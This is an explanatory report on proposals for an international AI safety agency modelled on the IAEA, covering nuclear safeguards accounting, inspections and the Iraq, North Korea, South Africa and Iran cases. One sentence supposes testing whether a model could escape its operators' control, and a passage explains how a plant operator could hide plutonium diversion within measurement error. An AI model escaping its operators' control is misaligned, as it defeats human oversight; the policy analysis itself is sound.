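# An International Agency for AI Safety on the Model of the IAEA: Design Options and Precedents

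## The IAEA and the proposal to copy it for AI

An international agency for AI safety is a proposed organisation of governments that would oversee the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its advocates often call it an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert material from civil nuclear programmes to bombs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, drew wide attention to the idea in May 2023, and the Secretary-General of the United Nations spoke in favour of it three weeks later. As of December 2026, no such agency exists.

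### The agency in Vienna

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would put it to use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. After three years of negotiation, governments settled on an agency that would mainly provide technical services and carry out inspections, rather than store and distribute uranium. The IAEA came into being on 29 July 1957, when its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force.

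The agency is part of the UN system, but it has its own members, about 180 states, and its own budget, and the UN Secretary-General cannot instruct it. All members sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year and approves the budget. The Board of Governors, which has 35 seats, makes most of the decisions. The outgoing Board fills 13 of them, mainly with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the Conference elects the other 22, taking regional balance into account. The Board also appoints the Director General for four years, subject to the Conference's approval. The Director General heads a professional staff of roughly 2,500, who may not take orders from any government, including their own.

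Article II of the Statute gives the agency two tasks. It must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and it must ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. Many member states mostly see the first task, through services such as training, help with radiotherapy and crop research, and published safety standards for reactors. The IAEA also runs an Incident and Emergency Centre, through which governments can share information and ask for assistance in a nuclear emergency (Akash Wasil, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, 2024). The checks against military use are called safeguards. In 1957 they covered only what the agency itself had supplied and what governments chose to place under its watch, so a country that built its own reactor and used its own uranium did not have to accept inspections.

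The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 5 March 1970, changed that, and most of the agency's inspection work now comes from it. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires it to sign an agreement with the IAEA that puts all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards, whoever supplied it.

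In return, Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms the right of non-nuclear-weapon states to civil nuclear technology, and Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states may not pass weapons to anyone or help others make them, but they need not open their own plants to inspectors, though all five have volunteered some. Critics have attacked this inequality from the start. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. About 190 states belong. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

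The IAEA and the NPT are separate, though people who propose copying the agency often conflate them. The treaty contains the ban on making bombs. The IAEA, which is thirteen years older than the treaty and not a party to it, checks compliance with the separate agreements that governments have signed under the treaty. An AI agency built on this pattern would also need a rule, agreed somewhere, about what developers may not do, or its inspectors would have nothing to check against. The IAEA's agreements are also with governments, even where a private company owns the reactor.

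### Frontier AI and the computing behind it

The proposed agency would monitor frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) instead defines frontier AI as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose a severe risk to public safety. In practice, the two definitions cover much the same models. They differ when the most capable model is not dangerous, or when a dangerous model is no longer among the most capable.

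Developers make such a model in a training run. Software feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or practice tasks and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. The computing power this takes, called compute, is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

Almost all of this arithmetic happens on specialised AI chips. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and developers get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take a single chip about 8,000 years. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, which at 700 watts each would draw 20 megawatts for the chips alone.

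That many chips have to be housed in a data centre, a large building with its own heavy power supply and cooling, or in several data centres with fast links between them. The finished weights fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

### Where the proposal came from

Legal scholars had discussed the IAEA as a model for AI before any company did; Hatz lists works from 2019 and 2021. Politicians picked up the version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post published on 22 May by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief executive, president and chief scientist. They defined superintelligence as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across the board). They wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for efforts to build it. Any project above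 a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely systems were deployed, and set the level of security developers had to maintain.

The three men thought the scheme might be workable because outsiders could track compute and energy use. They suggested that companies first adopt parts of the future rules voluntarily and that individual countries then put them into law. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. Separately, the three suggested two ways to coordinate the leading development efforts that went beyond inspection. Major governments could set up a joint project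 for many of those efforts to join, or there could be a collective agreement, backed by the new agency, to cap how fast capability at the frontier grows each year.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea on 12 June 2023. He said that the loudest warnings about AI came from its developers, some of whom had put the danger on a par with nuclear war (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023). He told reporters the same day that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today" (*UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body*, China Daily, 2023). Reuters presented this as support for a proposal by AI executives (*UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, MalaysiaNow, 2023). Guterres added that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create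 such a body (*UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, Organiser, 2023), a caveat that many headlines left out.

Five weeks later, Guterres broadened the idea at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). ICAO sets standards for air travel and audits how governments apply them, while the IPCC summarises research and does not carry out inspections. Guterres wanted the new entity to help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and administer whatever monitoring governments agreed on. He also acknowledged the obstacles. Powerful models were already available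 to the public, AI tools could move around the world leaving very little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

Altman returned to the comparison on 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years off and that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). Above all, he wanted the body to be able to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances", a phrase also quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Only a couple of years away from true superintelligence’*. He made the suggestion in a single sentence near the end of a speech that mainly argued against concentrating AI in any one company or country. He did not mention the powers listed in 2023 (inspection,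 audits, limits on deployment), so it would be a stretch to read the speech as a renewal of the whole 2023 plan.

OpenAI's position has continued to change since then. In September 2026 the company called for a global coalition on AI safety under US leadership, which suggests a US-led club more than a universal agency (Brendan Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). By the start of December Altman was proposing limits, adjustable over time, on how far AI systems may surpass humans (Webindia123, *I love people more*, 2026). This proposal resembles the growth cap of 2023. Meanwhile, a candidate to succeed Guterres at the UN called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

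### One name for several agencies

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" may want agencies whose work would hardly overlap. Wasil surveyed the proposals in 2024 and found that they generally involve setting and monitoring safety standards and spreading the benefits of advanced AI around the world. Some would also have the agency monitor chips to verify that their owners use them for safe purposes, much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

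A standard-setting agency would employ engineers and lawyers to write down what a careful developer does. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, seems to have had roughly this in mind when he backed a "global standards body" in the summer of 2026. That body is one of several rival schemes from companies and governments that Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* collects. An inspectorate for data centres would need people on site to count chips and ask what they are running, but it would not need to judge what makes a model safe.

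An agency that tests models would need access to the models themselves, and scientists who can tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon or escape its operators' control. The international authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would both test and inspect. An agency that distributes AI's benefits would spend its budget on access and training for countries without frontier developers, much like the part of the IAEA that sends radiotherapy equipment to hospitals. Wasil also sees a use for an emergency desk that keeps governments in contact when an AI system causes a crisis.

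The real IAEA does some of each, which is partly why the label is applied to such different proposals. But its powers vary by task. Safeguards inspections are binding on the states that have signed up to them. Except in projects that the agency itself assists, its safety standards bind a country only if that country adopts them, and national regulators license the reactors. The IAEA cannot order a power station to shut down or tell an operator how many reactors to build. An authority that restricts the deployment of AI models, as OpenAI proposed, would therefore have a power that the IAEA has never had, and would in this respect be stronger than the phrase "something like an IAEA" suggests.

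### What scholars take from the comparison

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and kept those that engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI. Her survey therefore shows how people who find the comparison worth making use it, but not how many experts reject it altogether, since a short dismissal would not have met her criteria.

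The works fall into four groups. The first covers the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, including the question of whether secrecy among scientists could have slowed the bomb. Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies in the US bomb programme and doubts that secrecy would buy much time for AI safety work either. The second group deals with rivalry between great powers and uses deterrence theory. The third concerns domestic regulation and draws on the nuclear power industry's principle that an operator must show in advance that its risks stay below a set limit. The fourth concerns international institutions and agreements, often with the IAEA as a model.

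Most of the analyses of the IAEA model that Hatz read stress its limits: the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the influence of private companies, and the lack of a shared belief in the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many conclude that nobody should copy any single existing institution, and several would combine functions from different ones.

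Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ. The comparison supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, provides warnings from schemes that failed, and makes ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. This is a persuasive defence of the scholarship, but it is less help to someone drafting an agency's charter because, as Hatz accepts, applying a policy from one field directly to the other requires close similarity. The claimed similarities therefore matter to the drafter, and three of them recur.

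One parallel that advocates of an AI agency draw between nuclear technology and AI is dual use. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need can also enrich it to the roughly 90 per cent that bomb-makers want. Advocates say that AI models useful in medicine could likewise help an attacker. In New Delhi, Altman gave the example of freely available biological models that might help people create new pathogens.

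Another reason for the comparison is the scale of the possible harm. Wasil recalls that at the first global AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic harm" from advanced AI. Hatz finds that the case for the comparison often rests mainly on this point, since nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe.

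The similarity most relevant to inspection is the reliance on a scarce physical input. Nuclear weapons require fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction, which is hard to produce. Several works in Hatz's survey give AI chips the same role, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, while data and algorithms are not physical or scarce in the same way. One proposal in the survey, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), takes its name from Eisenhower's speech and outlines a bargain similar to the NPT's, in which members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-members. In another of the surveyed works, Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control, provided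 that inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods early enough.

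## How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards consist largely of bookkeeping and checks on the books. A government tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors visit to see whether the material is still there. The inspectors' rights depend on the safeguards agreement the government has signed. The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows a model text from 1972 and covers even material that the government has failed to report. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only specified plants and materials. The five nuclear-weapon states each offer a list of facilities, and the IAEA picks some to inspect.

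In a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA looks for declared material that has gone missing, secret production at declared plants, and material or activities that the government never declared (IAEA 2022). Until the 1990s it concentrated on material at declared sites, where most of its routine work still takes place.

Safeguards are hardest to apply at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan, for example, is designed to handle roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year.

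### Declaring the plant and its contents

Under a rule that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1992, a government sends the agency early design information as soon as it decides to build or authorise a nuclear facility. The older deadline was 180 days before nuclear material entered the facility, typically late in construction. The government fills in a questionnaire about the layout, the quantities and flow of nuclear material, and how the operator will track that material. Inspectors then compare the finished building with the design, and they may repeat the check at any time until they have confirmed that the facility is permanently out of service.

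The agency uses the design to divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where it can measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or remains. It also chooses the "strategic points" where inspectors will take measurements or install equipment. If one step of the process involves a commercial secret, the government can ask for a separate balance area around that step, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without studying the step itself.

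A country new to safeguards sends the agency a list of all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. From then on, each plant's operator keeps a ledger, which counts plutonium in grams, and the government reports each month's changes to the agency within 30 days of the month's end. Every export should appear as another country's import, so the agency compares governments' reports. It queries mismatches above about 0.002 of a significant quantity (roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb), which is 16 grams for plutonium.

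These accounts do not cover all nuclear material. Full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so it leaves out mines and ore. A government may also take material out of safeguards for a military use that its agreements do not forbid, such as a submarine reactor, once it has arranged with the agency when safeguards will stop and resume. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted in its response to the agency's report for 2025 that the agency was still consulting countries with plans for nuclear-powered vessels.

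### The yearly stocktake

Usually once a year, the operator halts the process, flushes as much material as possible out of the pipes, and measures everything on hand. Inspectors arrive during or shortly after this stocktake. They first compare the ledger with the plant's operating records, then compare both with the government's reports. After that, they select containers at random and measure the contents themselves.

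Inspectors use some instruments that measure nuclear material from outside its container. Gamma-ray detectors identify isotopes by the energy of the radiation they emit. Neutron counters estimate the mass of plutonium from neutrons that arrive almost simultaneously, which indicates that they came from the same fission. Used fuel in a storage pond makes the water around it glow faintly blue, and inspectors can look for this glow through a viewer to tell real fuel from a dummy. These methods are good at detecting when a container is missing most of its contents. Detecting that an operator has taken a little from many containers requires greater precision, so inspectors take small samples for chemical analysis, often at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria.

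The results go into one formula:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

If a plant began the year with 400 kg of plutonium, received 8,000 kg and shipped 7,900 kg, its books should show 500 kg. If the stocktake finds 480 kg, then 20 kg is unaccounted for.

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is called "material unaccounted for". In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, which people can count, it should be zero, and any other figure points to a mistake or diversion. In a plant that handles liquids and powders, it is almost never exactly zero, because instruments have errors and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate it. The figure can even be negative, when the plant measures more plutonium than its records show.

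An operator who wants to steal plutonium for the government can hide the theft in two ways. He can remove some and record the smaller stock that remains, hoping that the material unaccounted for will pass as measurement error. Or he can remove some and leave the records unchanged. The records then balance, but some containers hold less than he has declared, and only the inspectors' own measurements can reveal this.

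### How much material, and how soon

The agency judges losses against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of that isotope. The figures allow for waste in manufacturing, so a bomb can contain less. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, used about 6 kg of plutonium.

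The sooner a government could turn nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon, the sooner inspectors need to notice that the material is missing. The IAEA estimates this conversion time by assuming that the government has already built the necessary workshops, tested the process, and made all the non-nuclear parts. The estimates exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. The table compares them with the detection goals that the agency has traditionally used to decide how often to inspect.

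| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

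For metal, the agency's goal for detection time is longer than the conversion time, so a government that had prepared everything in advance could finish the metal parts for a bomb between two monthly visits, though it would still have to assemble the weapon. The agency now plans inspections country by country and can accept longer intervals where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

### What the accounts cannot detect

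The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent when the operator of a reprocessing plant balances its plutonium accounts. That figure dates from the 1970s and reflects operating experience. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, it gives a standard error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

If the agency accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has to ignore any shortfall below 132 kg, or 1.645 standard errors of 80 kg each, because measurement error alone would exceed that figure one year in twenty. A theft must exceed that limit by another 1.645 standard errors to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering an alarm. The yearly balance would therefore reliably detect only losses of about 263 kg of plutonium or more, which is about 33 significant quantities. The theft of a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6 per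 cent.

The IAEA gives 1 per cent as an example of a false-alarm rate, which is low because each alarm means an investigation and possibly an accusation. At that rate, the detectable loss rises to about 318 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the original odds, the operator would have to cut the uncertainty from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

Most plants are easier to check. The expected uncertainty is 0.5 per cent for plants that make plutonium fuel, 0.3 per cent for those that make uranium fuel and 0.2 per cent for enrichment plants. Most of these plants also handle far less bomb-usable material. An ordinary power reactor holds fuel in assemblies that inspectors can count.

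More frequent material balances make theft easier to detect, up to a point. A monthly balance at the same plant would cover about 667 kg of plutonium. If the error shrank in proportion, the standard error would be 6.7 kg, and inspectors could detect a sudden loss of 22 kg within weeks of the theft rather than at the end of the year. In practice the gain is smaller, because each balance requires a new measurement of the plutonium still in the tanks, which has its own error.

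Theft is harder to detect when it is spread over many months. Someone who took 5 kg a month would have 60 kg after a year, but each month's shortfall would usually stay below the limit. The agency can add up the twelve monthly balances. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel out, and the agency would detect the theft about 83 per cent of the time. But if an instrument has the same error every month, the yearly error is again 80 kg and the chance of detection falls to about 19 per cent. Monthly balances also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5 per cent risk of one, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent even if nothing is stolen.

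### Seals and cameras between visits

Because measurement cannot establish whether material is missing from a plant like this, the agency also tries to make it hard for anyone to move material unobserved. Once inspectors have measured a container's contents, they can seal it. If the seal and the container are intact at the next visit, the inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement. Some seals are simple wire loops with unique markings. Others send light through a fibre-optic loop and use a battery-powered circuit to record each time the loop is opened or closed.

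Cameras cover storage areas and the routes out of them. Radiation detectors at doorways register passing nuclear material, and other instruments measure the material as it is processed, with no inspector present. If the government agrees, the equipment sends encrypted data to the agency in Vienna, with a digital check that the data came from that device. The equipment also reports its own condition, so the agency learns of faults or tampering in time to act.

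A broken seal does not prove theft, since a worker may have snapped it by accident or cut it in an emergency. When the agency finds one, it measures the material again with the instruments described above. Where remeasurement would be difficult, as with used fuel in a welded storage cask, the agency normally uses two surveillance or sealing methods at once, in case one fails.

### Routine, ad hoc and special inspections

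Most inspections are routine. Inspectors check that reports match records, measure material, and look into possible causes of any shortfall. They have access only to the strategic points and records that the government and the agency have agreed on. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere. It may make some routine visits without notice.

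Surprise inspections help prevent particular kinds of cheating. At a plant that makes reactor fuel, for example, the operator may send each day's figures to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors may then arrive at short notice to compare the figures with the material at the plant, when it is too late for the operator to change them. Inspectors can also visit two plants at about the same time, so that neither can borrow material from the other to hide a shortage.

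The model agreement also limits how much the agency may inspect. A site that neither holds nor handles more than 5 kg of plutonium a year, or an equivalent amount of uranium, gets at most one routine inspection a year. A reactor gets at most 50 person-days of inspection a year. For larger plutonium plants, the yearly limit is 30 person-days multiplied by the square root of the stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. The plant with 8,000 kg could receive up to about 2,680 person-days, enough to keep seven inspectors there every day of the year. The government must also accept each inspector before that person can work in the country.

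Ad hoc inspections mainly serve to set up the system. After a country's first report, and until it and the agency have agreed on strategic points, inspectors may go wherever the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates there is nuclear material. They also use ad hoc inspections to check material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived.

A special inspection is an extra visit beyond the usual number or one that covers places inspectors do not usually see. The agency can seek one when a government reports an unusual loss, or when the government's explanations and the results of routine inspections do not give the agency enough information to do its job. It must first consult the government, and it needs the government's agreement for access to any additional place. If the Board decides that the matter is essential and urgent, it can call on the government to act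 without delay.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

The rules for routine inspections work well for declared plants but are much less useful for finding hidden ones, even though a comprehensive agreement already covers any nuclear material inside them. After Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme was discovered in 1991, the agency looked for ways to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of these measures needed new legal powers, so in 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, which each government can choose to sign.

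A government that has signed the Additional Protocol must report on its research related to nuclear fuel production, every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, factories that make certain nuclear equipment, and exports of such equipment, in addition to its nuclear material. The first declaration is due within 180 days, updates are due by 15 May each year, and export reports are due every quarter. Anyone building a secret enrichment plant would have to keep it out of these declarations and hide the related research and equipment orders.

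The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site to check that nothing undeclared is there, and they can visit other declared locations, such as a centrifuge factory, to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The agency can also ask to take environmental samples at a location the government has not declared. If the government cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency another way, for example by offering access to a neighbouring site. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, but only two hours, or less in exceptional cases, for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting. It may not use these rights to check every declaration mechanically.

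Inspectors use environmental sampling to look for traces of past nuclear work. They wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for uranium and plutonium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can reveal the uranium's enrichment level. If a plant has declared enrichment to 5 per cent and a cloth carries a particle at 60 per cent, the operator will have to explain the difference, though the particle may have arrived on second-hand equipment. Inspectors can also carry contamination, so they work in pairs and can first swipe their own hands and clothes for comparison. Under a comprehensive agreement, the agency can already take swipes during ordinary inspections. The protocol extends sampling to more places, but the agency cannot sample across a wide area until the Board has approved the method.

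A government that worries inspectors will see trade secrets or learn how to enrich uranium can ask for managed access, under which it and the agency agree on how to shield such information. Under the protocol, these arrangements must still let the agency do the work needed to give credible assurance that the location holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

### Comparing three streams of information

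In Vienna, a group of analysts for each country compares three kinds of information. The government supplies the first in its accounts, design information and other declarations. The agency gathers the second from inspections, samples, cameras and its own calculations of the material balance. The third comes from other sources, which are satellite images, scientific papers, trade statistics, news reports and tips from other governments, such as reports that they refused to sell a country certain equipment. The IAEA says the first two kinds make up the great majority of the information it uses.

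The outside information is useful mostly when it contradicts what a government has declared. For example, a university team might publish a paper on separating uranium isotopes with lasers when its government has declared no such research. Customs data might show a company importing large amounts of a metal used in centrifuges when the country claims to have no enrichment plant. Either could have an innocent explanation. The analysts can ask the government to explain and, if it has signed the Additional Protocol, send inspectors to the laboratory or factory where the protocol allows.

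To decide where to look, the analysts work out every plausible route the country could take to obtain one significant quantity in metal form. One route might combine used fuel from a declared reactor, a secret run at a declared reprocessing plant, and a hidden workshop to make the metal. The analysts consider what the country could technically do and leave aside whether its leaders want a bomb. They then write a plan for the year that concentrates inspections on the most important steps.

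If a country has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the agency's analysts find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The agency calls this the broader conclusion and first drew it in 1999. It may then inspect some of the country's declared plants less intensively, reasoning that diverted material is less useful to a government with no secret plant to process it. Without the protocol, the agency's yearly conclusion covers only declared material.

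The agency describes these conclusions as credible assurance and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible. A refusal to let inspectors in counts as a possible anomaly even when nothing else suggests that material is missing. The Secretariat reports the results to the Board each year in the Safeguards Implementation Report.

### The current workload

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and by 30 June 2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations with nuclear material. The total includes inspections, design checks and visits under the Additional Protocol. The average was a little over two activities per location, but inspectors spend far more time at a large plutonium plant than at a hospital with a few grams of uranium.

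The agency does not reach the same kind of conclusion for every state. For India, Israel and Pakistan, it concluded for 2024 only that the items under safeguards had remained in peaceful activities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For the five nuclear-weapon states, its conclusion covered only material in the facilities it had selected, and those governments may lawfully have withdrawn some of that material. The agency draws no conclusion for a group of countries with little or no nuclear material, because they still have an old version of the small quantities protocol, a simplified agreement that gives the agency too little scope to check. The Board authorised a replacement in 2005, but these governments have not adopted it.

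War has affected safeguards work in Ukraine and Iran. For 2025, the agency could still draw a conclusion for Ukraine, but not for previously declared material at key sites in Iran, according to a statement by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. Iran had not let inspectors back into the facilities hit in the attacks of June 2025. The unverified material includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). At the 60 per cent enrichment the agency reported before the attacks, this contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

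The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect any loss of highly enriched uranium within a month. In March 2026, its Director General told the Board of Governors that inspectors had not had access to Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months, and that a check was "long overdue" by standard practice (IAEA Director General, 2026).

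## What IAEA inspectors found, missed and could not enforce

Several countries, including Iran, have hidden nuclear work from the IAEA or shut out its inspectors. Arguments about whether the agency works mostly concern four cases: Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Iran.

### Iraq: a secret programme beside inspected reactors

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel of its research reactors, some of which was highly enriched uranium. They always found the fuel there, and the agency raised no alarm. Routine inspections covered only agreed points, and elsewhere at Tuwaitha Iraqi engineers were developing calutrons, large magnetic machines that separate uranium isotopes. Iraq was also building enrichment halls at Tarmiya and a weapons design centre at Al Atheer, and it had declared neither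 site.

The agency learned the extent of this only after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 let inspectors go anywhere in the country. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air as inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away. In September, Iraqi officials kept a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the weapons programme. The inspectors concluded that Iraq had made no more than a few grams of weapons-grade material, and they destroyed or removed what they found.

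After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq decided to build a single bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking, a plan it kept secret until 1995. Inspectors found the fuel intact in November 1990, and allied bombing stopped the project two months later. Visits every six months would probably have been too infrequent to catch this, since by the agency's own estimates such fuel can be turned into bomb parts within three months.

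The IAEA did much better in Iraq the second time. In March 2003, after three months of renewed inspections, its Director General told the Security Council that his staff had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies had already made up their minds, and invaded two weeks later. Their own search afterwards found no such programme either.

### North Korea: detection without enforcement

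North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it extracted about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped equipment in the reprocessing laboratory for traces. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium-241. The americium builds up at a known rate as one of the plutonium isotopes decays, so the amount present shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991, but could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

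The waste from the earlier separations probably held the answer. US satellite photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like waste stores, one of them under fresh earth and trees. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions.

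North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed to watch the freeze, which covered about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after US officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and separated the plutonium in the rods. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

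The inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months of arriving, and later kept the material for several bombs under constant watch. Neither was enough, because nobody stopped North Korea from expelling them. They returned in 2007, and North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The agency has since relied mainly on satellite images. In November 2026 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that North Korea had extended the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

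### South Africa: a government that wanted to prove its case

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in July 1991. Inspectors who arrived that November had to establish whether the government had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made, even though no outsider had observed its production.

Inspectors used daily records from South Africa's enrichment plant to calculate how much uranium it should have produced, then compared the result with the declared stock. President F. W. de Klerk did not admit until March 1993 that the uranium had been in bombs. His government then let inspectors visit the former weapons workshops, interview staff and watch workers disable two test shafts in the Kalahari desert. It had already destroyed most of the bomb designs and related technical papers, which made the program's history harder to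 reconstruct. In September 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign that the declared stock was incomplete.

That wording is cautious because errors in the old records could hide some uranium, as measurement errors can at a reprocessing plant. Other governments accepted the finding largely because South Africa had offered far more access than its agreement required and had no evident reason to secretly keep a bomb. The same gaps in a hostile government's records would have left much more doubt.

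### Iran up to the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed two sites that Iran had not declared: an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) connects these efforts with the Amad Plan, Iran's secret weapons project at the time. Leaving an unfinished plant undeclared was not in itself a breach, because Iran was still under an older rule that set a later deadline for providing design information. But inspectors soon established that Iran had imported uranium without reporting it and had used some of it in undeclared experiments.

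Iran renovated the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran while delaying the inspectors' sampling there for months. Cloth swipes still picked up particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts, and tests on parts from Pakistan later supported much of that explanation. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, but never ratified it.

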